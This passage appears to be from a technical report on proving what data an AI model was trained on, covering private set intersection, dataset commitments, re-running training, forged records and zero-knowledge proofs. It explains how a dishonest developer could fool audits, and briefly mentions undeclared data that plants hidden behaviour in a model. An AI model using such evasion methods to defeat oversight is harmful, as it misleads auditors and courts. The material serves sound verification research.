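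Giving each document its own secret salt prevents these tests, but it also prevents the publisher from searching for its article. The publisher cannot compute the article's salted hash, so it does not know where the article would appear in a sorted tree. The developer can still prove that a document is included by revealing that document's salt, but it cannot prove absence this way, because the article could be anywhere in the tree, depending on its salt.

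Using one secret key for the whole collection avoids part of this problem. The developer transforms every document's hash with the same key, so each document has exactly one possible value, but outsiders cannot compute that value without the developer's help. The developer can then limit how many documents anyone may look up.

### Comparing two secret collections

The publisher may not want to show its list either, especially if it includes unpublished work. Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that their collections have in common without revealing the others. One family of methods uses the secret key just described:

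1. The developer transforms the hashes of all its documents with its key, k.
2. The publisher disguises the hash of each article and sends it to the developer, which applies the key without learning what the article is.
3. The publisher removes the disguise and checks whether the result is among the developer's transformed hashes.

In a simple version, the publisher turns the article's hash into a number x, picks a secret random number r and sends xʳ. The developer raises this to the power k and returns xʳᵏ. The publisher then removes the exponent r to get xᵏ, which it can compare with the developer's list. The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody can feasibly work out k or r from the values exchanged.

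These methods already work on collections as large as the one in the dispute. *Scalable private set intersection based on ot extension* compared two sets of a billion items in 2018. Badrinarayanan, Kumaresan and colleagues made this much faster in *A Plug-n-Play Framework for Scaling Private Set Intersection to Billion-sized Sets* by dividing the items at random among many smaller comparisons and padding these to equal size so that the divisions reveal nothing.

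The publisher's case is more lopsided, with 10,000 articles on one side and a billion documents on the other. *Labeled PSI from Homomorphic Encryption with Reduced Computation and Communication* (Cong, Cruz Moreno and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for such cases. Hetz and colleagues developed another for messaging apps, which need to find out which of a user's contacts have an account. The table uses figures from Badrinarayanan and colleagues and from Hetz and colleagues.

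| Method | Items compared | Time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scalable private set intersection based on ot extension* | A billion with a billion | 34.2 hours | Two servers in total |
| Badrinarayanan and colleagues | A billion with a billion | 83 minutes | Six servers on each side |
| Cong and colleagues | 1,024 with over two billion | More than 35 seconds | Less than 80 megabytes exchanged |
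| Hetz and colleagues | 1,024 with over two billion | Less than 2 seconds, after a setup stage | Two servers that must not collude |

Part of the improvement from 34.2 hours to 83 minutes comes from using more machines. For comparison, exchanging unprotected hashes took 74 minutes on the older setup. The method of Hetz and colleagues would need ten rounds, or about 20 seconds, for the publisher's 10,000 articles. Roughly one lookup in 500 million gives a false match, so the chance of any false match among the articles is about 1 in 54,000.

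These figures are for exact matches. To catch edited copies, the parties could compare runs of words, but comparing half a trillion runs would take about 500 times as long as comparing a billion items. With the method of Badrinarayanan and colleagues, that would be about a month on the same machines.

Dishonesty is a harder problem than cost. Badrinarayanan and colleagues assume that both sides follow the protocol, on the grounds that the parties have probably already agreed to behave honestly, but opponents in a lawsuit may not have. The developer could leave the 10,000 articles out of the set it enters, or apply the wrong key to the publisher's requests so that nothing matches. The publisher could enter a competitor's web crawl instead of its own articles, to find out what else the developer used. A court could require both sides to commit to their sets first, but the protocol would then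 also have to check that they entered those same sets.

Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, builds a protocol around two such commitments. A bank suspects that a financial technology company has trained a model on stolen customer records, but the bank might break European privacy law by disclosing the records to prove it. Under the protocol, the bank commits to the records it has authorised and the company commits to its training data, both before training. An auditor can then check each training record against the authorised set without seeing its contents. The check adds 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record, regardless of the dataset's size. For a billion documents, that would be 20 terabytes and, if the checks ran one after another, 52 days.

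Sharma's protocol uses one commitment to the columns of the training table to prove that training was correct, and another to its rows to compare records with the bank's. The protocol does not ensure that both commitments describe the same data, so a dishonest company might prove correct training on one table and authorisation for another. Sharma names closing this gap as the highest priority for further work.

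### Which model, which data, and since when?

A dataset commitment can prove what was in a collection, but not that the developer trained a particular model on it. The developer could commit to a clean collection and train on another, or train on the committed documents plus the publisher's articles. Proving the link requires checking the training itself, either by re-running parts of it or with a zero-knowledge proof. Without that check, a valid proof that the articles are absent from the collection doesn't show that the collection contains all the training data.

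The date of the commitment matters too. If the developer publishes its root after the publisher complains, it may have deleted the articles first. A root published before training rules this out if the developer cannot backdate it. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) suggests using an append-only log, where people can add entries but not alter old ones. Its examples are a blockchain, the public logs of website security certificates, and git, a system for tracking changes to files. Git is the weakest of these because the owner of a repository can rewrite its history unless other people hold copies.

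A timestamp proves that the developer had computed the root by a certain date, but it doesn't prevent the developer from publishing several roots. The developer could commit to one collection with the articles and another without them, and later open whichever suited it. The entry should therefore name the model and the training run. Akgül and colleagues propose that a notary record the dataset commitment and hashes of the starting model and the training rules before training begins. *OVIG* (2026) also fixes the order of the data. Each leaf includes its item's position, and the public record specifies the training settings, so others can reconstruct which data the developer should use at each step.

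A commitment also doesn't preserve the data. A developer that later deletes the documents or loses the salts can no longer open the commitment, and nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash. A court would have to decide what to infer from the developer's inability to open it.

No major commercial developer appears to publish commitments to its training data. In January 2026, Shen and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had posted prose descriptions of varying detail under California's disclosure law. They listed committing to datasets before training as a direction for research, and found no policy that requires developers to say whether a particular document is in their training data. They note that such answers would be hard to verify without access to the data. A commitment would at least stop a developer from changing the dataset between answers.

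Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0* produces certificates that tie a model to hashes of its training inputs, but it is a proof of concept that covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, open-source software for proving which model wrote an answer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). FlashProve does not cover training data, but a publisher that queries a commercial service could use such a proof to check that the model answering is the one named in a commitment.

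## Checking the link between data and model by re-running training

A developer that has committed to a dataset still has to show that it trained the model only on that dataset. Training is a computation, so a verifier can in principle repeat it. Using the same starting weights (the numbers a model consists of), the same documents in the same order and the same code, the verifier should get the same model. If the developer secretly added the publisher's 10,000 articles, the verifier's model will differ from the developer's.

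Repeating a whole training run takes as much computing as the original. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Most proposals therefore have the verifier repeat only parts of the run.

### Saved checkpoints and a fixed order

During training, developers routinely save copies of the model, called checkpoints. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed using them as evidence of who had trained a model. The owner keeps the checkpoints and a record of the data used between them, and a verifier repeats some of the training steps to see whether one checkpoint leads to the next. A thief who copied only the finished model would not have this record. The proposal assumed that faking one would take at least as much computation as training the model, but *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You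 Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that it can take less.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggested that a trust holding public training data could demand the same record from a developer to check that it had used no other data. The trust would also have to check the starting weights, because if they came from an earlier run on private data, every later step would still look correct.

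A developer that hides part of its data is a harder opponent than a thief, because it may be willing to spend more on a false record than it spent on training. Choi and colleagues designed their protocol, proof of training data, with this opponent in mind:

1. The developer hashes every document, then hashes all those hashes together with a short number of its choice. The result is the seed, which determines the random starting weights and the order of the documents.
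2. It trains the model and saves a checkpoint after each segment of the data.
3. It gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed and checks the starting weights and the order.
5. It runs a cheap test on every segment, then chooses which segments to re-run. It takes the suspicious ones and some others at random.
6. For each of these, it loads the checkpoint from before the segment, trains on the segment's documents and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

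The verifier measures the gap between the re-run's final weights and the reported checkpoint relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. A gap of 0.01 means the re-run ended 1% of that distance away from the checkpoint.

The seed makes it hard to alter the training record afterwards. Removing one article from the declared dataset changes the seed, which changes the order of all the other documents. If a developer trained on an article and later declared a dataset without it, the developer's checkpoints wouldn't match the new order.

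### What the cheap test caught and missed

A model predicts a document best shortly after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this with the loss:

memorisation = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document

For a document the model has just trained on, this value jumps at the next checkpoint and then slowly declines. The verifier looks for the jump in a random 1% of each segment's documents. This check and the checks on the seed together take about 1.3% of the computing used for training.

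The researchers tried several kinds of false record on a 124-million-parameter model, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text.

| What the developer did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Joined the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints to smooth over such a join | The invented checkpoints failed the memory test |
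| Declared data that it had not trained on | The memory test flagged the segment, even when only 5% of the data was missing |
| Trained on extra data that it had not declared | The memory test missed it, but re-running the segment exposed it |

The last row is the publisher's case. The memory test fails there because the verifier can only test documents it knows about. Re-running training detected the extra data when it made up 50% of a segment and resembled the rest, or when it made up 5% and was computer code. Additions of this size also made the weights move unusually far, so the verifier knew where to look. Choi and colleagues concede that modest additions to a few segments would go undetected, and that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

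The publisher does have a list of suspect articles, though, and a verifier with all the checkpoints could use them to run the memory test on those articles. This might work better than testing only the finished model, since Banaei and colleagues found that most of a document's effect can fade during later training. Choi and colleagues did not measure how well the test would work for a few undeclared documents.

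### How many segments to re-run

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs s segments at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false segment ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ˢ

A verifier who re-runs 300 randomly chosen training segments will find at least one false segment about 95% of the time if 1% of segments are false, but only about 3% of the time if one in 10,000 is.

Suppose the developer divided its billion documents into 10,000 segments of 100,000 each. All of the publisher's articles would fit into one segment and make up only a tenth of it. To have a 95% chance of re-running that segment, the verifier would have to re-run 9,500 of the 10,000 segments.

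*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that each step after the false segment can be a correct computation from an altered starting point. The articles would keep influencing the model, but every check outside that segment would succeed.

The developer must also not know in advance which segments the verifier will choose, or it could cheat in the others. In *SciCheck* (2026), the verifier chooses segments using a random value, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, that does not exist until the developer has committed to its checkpoints. Xia and colleagues propose a public source of random numbers for the same purpose.

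A verifier might do better by checking unusual steps than by choosing steps at random. *Proof-of-Learning* recommended checking the steps that changed the weights most, but Fang and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit such a rule to steer the verifier towards steps the developer has chosen. Xia and colleagues combine the two approaches, drawing some checks from the most unusual steps and the rest at random from the whole run. When the false steps used the wrong learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, this method cut audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. When the developer had skipped steps instead, few of them looked unusual, and in one such case the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checking. The researchers also set the number of checks using the locations of the false steps, which a real verifier would not know.

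The developer could instead spread the articles out, with one in each segment. The record of every segment would then be false, and re-running any one of them would be enough to expose this if the verifier could detect the effect of one document among 100,000. Whether the verifier could do so depends on how closely an honest re-run matches the original.

### Why an honest re-run gives different numbers

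Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train models, split long sums among thousands of parallel calculations. Different chips split them differently, so re-running training on another chip can give different results. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes, including random number generators that produce different sequences on different hardware from the same seed. Even the same chip can give different results, because the software may time several routines during the run and choose the fastest. The differences start in the last digits but can grow over thousands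 of training steps.

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated single training steps on small networks and measured how much the resulting weights differed. For one image classifier, the difference was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of chip and 10⁻⁷ on another type. With the software set to use fixed routines, the difference was exactly zero on the same type of chip but about 10⁻⁶ on the other. The difference reached 6 × 10⁻⁴ in another network that used bfloat16, a faster number format with fewer digits.

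The verifier has to choose how large a difference to tolerate between the original training run and the re-run. A verifier that measured differences of 10⁻⁸ on its own chips and allowed nothing larger would reject an honest developer that had used other chips. A tolerance loose enough for every chip could let a dishonest developer hide small changes in the data. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody understands this numerical noise well enough to choose the best threshold.

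### Forged records and proofs of repudiation

A developer could use that tolerance to deny having trained on a document. Each training step averages the effects of a batch of documents, and a different batch may change the weights in almost the same way. The developer can therefore write a false record that replaces the disputed document with others. The record will pass the check if the resulting differences in the weights stay within the tolerance.

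In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) call such a record a proof of repudiation. They produced valid proofs for at least 98.8% of the training items in a collection of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a collection of small photographs. The method failed for unusual items, which had no close substitute.

The record shows that the developer could have obtained almost the same model without the item. Kong and colleagues think this is enough to cast doubt on a membership test. But the name "repudiation" is misleading, because the record doesn't show that the developer left the item out. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, the models had been trained on every item that the records "repudiated".

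Suliman and colleagues found that a careful verifier would catch most forgeries. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in the two more precise number formats, and about 100 times in bfloat16. Replacing a single example in a batch of 100 was harder to detect. In bfloat16, the resulting error was sometimes no larger than the honest one. But it varied during training, and a forger has to succeed every time the example appears.

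This exception matters for the publisher because developers train language models on large batches, often in bfloat16, and one article has very little effect on a large batch's average. But the largest network in these experiments had 5.7 million parameters, so they can't show how well forgery would work on a commercial model.

A commitment to the contents of each batch, published during training, stops the developer from substituting documents later. The seed that Choi and colleagues use also prevents the developer from choosing convenient substitutes, because it determines which documents belong in each segment. Alternatively, the verifier could allow no error at all. Suliman and colleagues consider this unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable, but several groups have tried to make training reproducible to the last digit even on different hardware.

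### Exact replay and refereed disputes

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the developer calculates with extra digits and then rounds the results, which removes most differences between chips. Two chips' results will still occasionally fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the developer also records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor follows that record when re-running the training. This method produced identical models on three types of GPU. The developer could in theory abuse the rounding record, but only to choose among models that differ in a few roundings, all trained on the declared data.

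In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) rewrote the basic operations so that every chip adds numbers in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues, from the same company, Gensyn, extended this to training on many chips at once. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips for 29.5 days. Anyone can re-run any of the roughly 81,000 training steps on ordinary hardware and compare the result with the original bit for bit.

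| Method | Largest model tested | Training time compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters, further training | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Arun and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, further training on one GPU | 2.3 times |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion parameters, full pre-training | About 5 times |

With exact replay, one extra article in a segment makes the results differ. A developer could no longer hide the publisher's articles within the tolerance by spreading them thinly, but it could still put them all in one place and hope that the verifier did not check there. Donaghy and colleagues address this by inviting many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the whole run. That works because they published all the data. If the data were secret, every additional volunteer would have to see some of it.

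Exact replay also lets a referee with little computing power settle a dispute between two parties that have both run the training. In the system of Arun and colleagues, each party sends hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. The parties then repeat that stretch of training with more closely spaced checkpoints until they narrow the dispute to a single step, and then to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee computes that operation itself, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee reaches the right verdict if at least one party is honest. *TAO* (2025) describes a version that doesn't need identical numbers, because it sets a separate tolerance for each operation.

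These systems suit a customer who pays another company to train a model on the customer's own data. They suit the publisher's dispute less well, because a second party would need the developer's secret data and would have to pay to repeat the entire training run.

Liu and Sharma's software avoids a second run by recording a fingerprint of the model at every step and replaying a random 1% of the steps while training continues. On models with up to 2 billion parameters, it lengthened training by at most 19%. It detected undeclared additions to the training data that the memory test of Choi and colleagues missed, and almost always caught those large enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model.

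In those experiments, the additions were spread evenly over the run. At about 700 tokens each, the publisher's 10,000 articles come to 7 million tokens. Donaghy and colleagues used 4.7 million tokens per step for most of their run, so the articles could all fit in two steps. Replaying a random 1% of steps would catch at least one of them only 2% of the time. The practical version also relies on a disguised program on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the developer cannot copy or alter it.

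### Who could do it, and at what cost

To re-run a segment, the verifier needs the segment's documents, the model's weights and the training code. In the invented case, 300 segments contain 30 million documents. The developer would be unlikely to give those to the publisher, and even less likely to give them to a competitor. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the auditor could be a non-profit organisation or a rival company that the customer trusts, but note that if the model is secret, the developer must be willing to show the auditor the weights. For a dispute about training data, that leaves a regulator, a court-appointed expert or an auditor whom both sides accept.

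Choi and colleagues suggest running the check on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The developer would give the verifier only hashes at first, then load the matching data and weights onto those computers. Secure hardware might eventually replace a trusted person. Choi and colleagues also suggest that the developer re-run a chosen segment itself and save more checkpoints along the way, so that the verifier has to repeat only a small piece. This would reduce both how much the verifier has to compute and how much data it sees.

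No developer appears to have published what it would cost to re-run the training of a leading commercial model. Suppose the original run used $500 million of computing. Repeating all of it would cost about the same again, re-running 300 of 10,000 segments would cost $15 million, and the memory test would cost about $6.5 million. If the developer had made the run exactly reproducible at five times the normal cost, the original would have cost $2.5 billion and the 300 segments $75 million. Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce their overhead, but partly because of it, they trained their model on a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, which scored higher on benchmarks. *OVIG* describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems built for speed.

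The developer also has to store checkpoints for the re-runs. For a model with a trillion parameters, the weights and the running averages that training needs would take about 12 terabytes per checkpoint at four bytes per number, or 120 petabytes for 10,000 checkpoints. *SciCheck* reduces this by periodically drawing segments to check while training is under way, which lets the developer delete the other checkpoints.

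The verifier also needs suitable hardware, which may be scarce or available only to the developer. *Hawkeye* (2026) partly addresses this problem. Xia and colleagues report that their method can exactly reproduce Nvidia GPUs' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor.

Some problems would remain even if a developer could afford to re-run training. In reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training, the model produces answers and learns from their scores, so much of the data does not exist when training begins. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol of Choi and colleagues does not apply there, because the developer cannot compute a seed from data it doesn't yet have. If the publisher's articles entered training at that stage, even a perfect re-run of pre-training would not reveal them.

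## Proving training with zero-knowledge proofs

A verifier who re-runs part of a training run has to see that part of the data. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can instead convince the verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, set out what this means for training in 2023. The developer publishes one commitment to its dataset and another to its model. It then proves that it knows a dataset D and a model M for which three things are true:

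- D matches the dataset commitment.
- M matches the model commitment.
- The stated training procedure turns D into M.

### What a valid proof guarantees

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou et al., 2026) defines three properties that such a proof needs. Completeness means that an honest developer can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts. This is unrelated to completeness of the data, which means that the committed documents are everything the model learned from. Soundness means that a developer has almost no chance of getting a proof accepted unless it knows a dataset and a model that fit the statement. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the dataset or the model except that they fit the statement.

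The publisher relies on the proof's soundness. If the proof covers every update from random starting weights to the finished model, the developer cannot have trained on the 10,000 articles without committing to them. The publisher would then need a second proof, for example from a sorted tree of hashes, that the committed dataset contains none of its articles. Together, the two proofs would show that the developer did not train the model on the articles, under whatever matching rule the parties had agreed on.

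Most of these systems let the verifier check a calculation without repeating it by turning it into polynomials, so that one false number produces a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. The verifier therefore checks the polynomial's value at a random point, chosen after the developer has committed to the polynomial. With a degree of a billion and 2²⁵⁵ points to choose from, a false polynomial would pass less than once in 10⁶⁷ attempts. The developer also mixes in random numbers so that the value reveals nothing about the data.

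### One design, step by step

Akgül and colleagues designed their October 2025 scheme for fine-tuning with adapters, small sets of added numbers that change while the original model stays fixed. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 adds the product of two thin matrices, which have only 65,536 numbers between them, so the developer has far fewer updates to prove. The scheme has five steps:

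1. Commit. The developer publishes the root of its tree of documents, a hash of the starting model and a hash of the training rules, which include the permitted licences.
2. Sample. The developer draws a batch of documents for each training step. In public mode, a shared seed determines their positions in the tree, and anyone can recompute them. In private mode, the positions stay secret, and the developer proves only that each document is in the tree.
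3. Prove the update. The developer proves that it computed the loss on that batch and worked out the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to a small change in each adapter number. It also proves that it changed the adapters by the stated rule. In its simplest form, the rule is: new value = old value − learning rate × gradient. Each proof includes a hash of the model before the step and another after it.
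4. Fold. If one proof leads from model 0 to model 1 and the next from model 1 to model 2, the developer can combine them into a single proof that leads from model 0 to model 2. It repeats this until one proof covers the whole run.
5. Verify. The verifier checks that proof against the published hashes and the hash of the finished model.

Proving one step took 16.8 seconds with adapters of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds with rank 16. Private sampling added 6.4% to the time. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in 0.18 seconds. One pass through the researchers' main collection of 200,000 examples, at 64 examples per step, would need 3,125 steps and about 15 hours of proving at rank 8. When the researchers secretly changed the learning rate, the proofs failed, as they should. The researchers do not report which model they fine-tuned or its size, so their times are hard to compare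 with anyone else's.

The scheme can also prove some claims about the data's properties. The researchers set quotas, such as at most 600 medical examples per pass, and the developer proved, without revealing which examples it had used, that it had kept to them. A regulator could in principle set a quota of zero for a forbidden category.

### Why neural networks are costly to prove

AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers very quickly. Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, about 256 bits long in many systems, so a chip has to build each multiplication from many smaller ones. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proof software did not use the fastest AI circuits on graphics processors until very recently.

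Fractions are also awkward to represent with whole numbers. With three decimal places, the developer writes 0.3 and 0.2 as 300 and 200. Their product is 60,000, which the developer must scale back down to 60 to represent 0.06. Garg and colleagues point out that this step follows every multiplication and takes a lot of computation to prove, because it is neither an addition nor a multiplication.

Exponentials and square roots cause similar trouble. The developer usually handles them by proving that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into proportions, took between 56% and 64% of the proving time for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

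Arithmetic modulo a prime can also let a dishonest developer prove false results. Modulo 7, the numbers 3 and 10 are the same, so a developer could "prove" that 3 divided by 2 is 5 with no remainder. A similar trick could make the smaller of two numbers appear larger. Melissaris and colleagues found gaps of this kind in earlier proofs of training and inference, and closed them in their own system by also proving that every number stays within its proper range. In the example, the quotient could then be at most 3, which rules out 5. A court's expert would therefore have to check both the proof and how the developer translated training into the proof system.

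The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of adapter training on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time. Committing to values is also slow. In one system, it took 463 seconds on a powerful server to commit to a single polynomial with 268 million coefficients and prove a statement about it.

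These requirements make it hard to prove anything about a model that already exists. The developer needs the intermediate values, and it must either train in arithmetic that suits the proof system or use a proof that tolerates small differences at each step. Akgül and colleagues allow such differences but acknowledge that a looser tolerance weakens the guarantee. In the publisher's dispute, the developer would probably have to repeat the training run, and the resulting model might differ slightly from the one it sells.

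### From a thousand parameters to billions

Garg and colleagues started with logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Their model had about 1,000 parameters and 262,144 training records. Ordinary training took about one second, while the proof took about 70 minutes, not counting a preparatory stage that the researchers did not time.

Two systems from 2024 extended proofs of training to neural networks that classify images. Kaizen proves each training step and combines the proofs. ZkAudit, described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, works in two stages (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). The developer first proves that the committed dataset produced the committed model. Auditors can then ask questions about the dataset or the model, and the developer proves that each answer is correct.

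Melissaris and colleagues developed a proof of training for XGBoost, a popular method for tables of data that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The proof sends every record down each finished tree and checks that every split was the best available, which avoids replaying the training. This shortcut does not work for neural networks, because their weights depend on a long series of updates and do not have to be the best possible. On three datasets, the largest with about 40,000 records, proving the training of 100 trees took 19 to 53 minutes over a fast local network and required the developer and the verifier to exchange between 52 and 154 gigabytes. Because the verifier takes part throughout, a publisher that had checked such a proof could not simply hand it to a court.

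Sharma's protocol for the bank also includes a proof that a model was trained on a table of data, but the proof does not tie that table to the records that the protocol compares with the bank's.

The table gives the measured costs. Liang and colleagues collected the figures for Kaizen and ZkAudit from the original papers. Each system ran on different hardware.

| System | Model and parameters | What the proving time covers | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
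|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 | Whole run | 70 minutes | Under 350 MB | 27 seconds |
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million | One step | 15 minutes | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| ZkAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million | One step | 5.5 minutes | 9 kB | 0.006 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | Language model of unreported size, adapters only | One step | 17 to 31 seconds | 4.1 MB for the whole run | 0.18 seconds for the whole run |
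| Melissaris and colleagues | 100 decision trees | Whole run | 19 to 53 minutes | 52 to 154 GB exchanged | Verifier takes part throughout |
| Liang and colleagues | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion | One evaluation, no training | 41 to 59 seconds | 17 to 20 MB | Under 0.5 seconds |

The last row reports a different kind of proof, by Liang and colleagues. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. The proof does not show which data produced the model. The times are sums of separate measurements on artificial numbers, not timings of complete proofs.

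Such a proof could still help the publisher, because some commercial services hide the token probabilities that membership tests need. With this method, a developer could supply a trustworthy loss for each article while keeping its model secret. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one proof covering 512 tokens would take about 131 seconds, so proving the loss on the first 512 tokens of all 10,000 articles would take about 15 days on one graphics processor. The proof would verify only the losses, so the publisher would still need well-matched comparison articles to infer whether its own were used in training.

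### The gap to a frontier training run

VeriLoRA appears to have proved actual training steps on the largest models so far. It covers adapter training on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues report that proving each step takes two to four minutes on one data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to a commercial run that used $500 million of computing, the proof would cost about $500 billion. The developer could finish sooner by proving many steps at once on separate machines, but this would not reduce the cost. Re-running all the training would cost only another $500 million, but somebody would have to see the data.

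The ratio would probably be worse for pre-training. VeriLoRA commits to the fixed weights only once, which takes about three to nine minutes. Pre-training changes all the weights at every step, so the developer would have to keep committing to new ones.

A second estimate comes from the reproducible 1.61-billion-parameter model that Donaghy and colleagues trained on 400 billion tokens. Without the fivefold overhead of exact reproducibility, its training would have taken about 0.8 chip-years. The fastest proof by Liang and colleagues for a model of roughly that size took 0.08 seconds per token. At that rate, proving only the model's predictions on the training text, without any of the updates, would take about 1,000 chip-years. This is about 1,300 times as much chip time as ordinary training, although the proofs ran on an older type of chip.

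### Leaving out the training steps

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, avoid most of this cost by not proving the training steps. In their setting, an authority such as a hospital signs a description of a dataset, which includes a commitment to its contents. A company receives the data and fine-tunes a model on it. For each layer, the company computes ΔW, the finished weights minus the starting weights. It also derives a list of random-looking numbers, v, from the secret values that it used to commit to the signature and the description. It then computes:

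B = ΔW₁v₁ + ΔW₂v₂ + … + ΔW_d v_d

If ΔW is (2, −1) and v is (3, 5), then B is 1. When a user asks the model a question, the company proves that the hospital's signature is valid, that ΔW is the difference between the two sets of weights, and that it computed B correctly. It also proves that a hash ties the signed description to the question and the answer.

Every statement on the list can be true of a model trained on other data. Suppose the company receives the hospital's signed dataset but fine-tunes its model on scraped forum posts. ΔW and B will be different, but the company can still truthfully prove every statement. No part of the proof connects ΔW to the contents of the dataset, although Namazi and colleagues describe their result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. Their formal test of soundness counts only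 one kind of forgery, a proof that relies on a description the authority never signed.

The proof guarantees only that the company has a dataset description signed by the hospital and has committed to particular weights. This might help a company show that it obtained a licensed dataset, but it cannot show that the company trained on that dataset, that it used no other data, or that the committed model wrote the answer. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining their system with separate proofs of training and inference, which would bring back the computation they set out to avoid.

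The reported speed is also uncertain. *ZKPROV* gives a proving time of 1.45 seconds for 32 layers on a laptop, but 122 seconds in a comparison with other systems, and does not explain the difference. The times for 8, 16 and 32 layers match those for one, two and three datasets to a hundredth of a millisecond.

### What even a perfect proof leaves open

Even if proofs required no extra computation and a developer could prove every step of its fine-tuning, the scheme of Akgül and colleagues would not show what the starting model was trained on. The scheme begins with a public model and identifies it only by a hash. If that model's maker trained it on the publisher's articles, the fine-tuning proof would still be valid, and the finished model might still reproduce them.

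To rule this out, the developer would need an unbroken chain of proofs from random weights, generated from a public seed, to the model that customers use. Allen and colleagues list as an open question what developers could feasibly prove about modern training, which involves randomness and many machines.

Proofs about licences or subject matter would still rely on the labels in the committed dataset. For instance, a medical example labelled "general" would not count towards the medical quota.

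The developer could also commit only to paraphrases of the articles and then truthfully prove that its dataset contains none of the originals. Akgül and colleagues attach a hash of the preprocessing code to each document, but their proof starts with the processed text, so it does not show that the developer ran that code.

Extending the proof back to the raw documents would require proving the paraphrasing too. DeepProve, one of the systems Xia and colleagues surveyed, can prove 174 tokens of generated text per minute for GPT-2, a very small language model by current standards. At that rate, proving the paraphrases of the publisher's 7 million tokens would take 28 days on one machine. The developer could still avoid the check by buying paraphrases from another company, because the developer's proof would then begin with the rewritten text.

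## Signed records and hardware attestation

If a zero-knowledge proof would take too much computation, a developer can still sign a statement about its training data with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true, so how much anyone can rely on the statement depends on who signed it and what the signer could observe.

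### Manifests and bills of materials

The simplest signed record is a manifest, which lists each file in a dataset with its hash, source and licence. Software companies list the components of their products in a similar record, called a bill of materials. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes several open projects that developers could use to document a model.

| Project | What it records |
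|---|---|
| AIBOM | The software a model depends on and other facts about the model |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Who released a model file, and that nobody has changed it since |
| SLSA | How somebody produced a file |
| in-toto | Who carried out each step of production, and in what order |
| C2PA | Where a photograph, text or dataset came from, and how it was edited |

The company that made the file or carried out the step normally signs the record. A verifier can check the signature, check that the files match the recorded hashes and, with in-toto, check whether the expected companies carried out the steps. If the company also enters the record in a public log such as Sigstore's, it can't replace the record later without leaving evidence.

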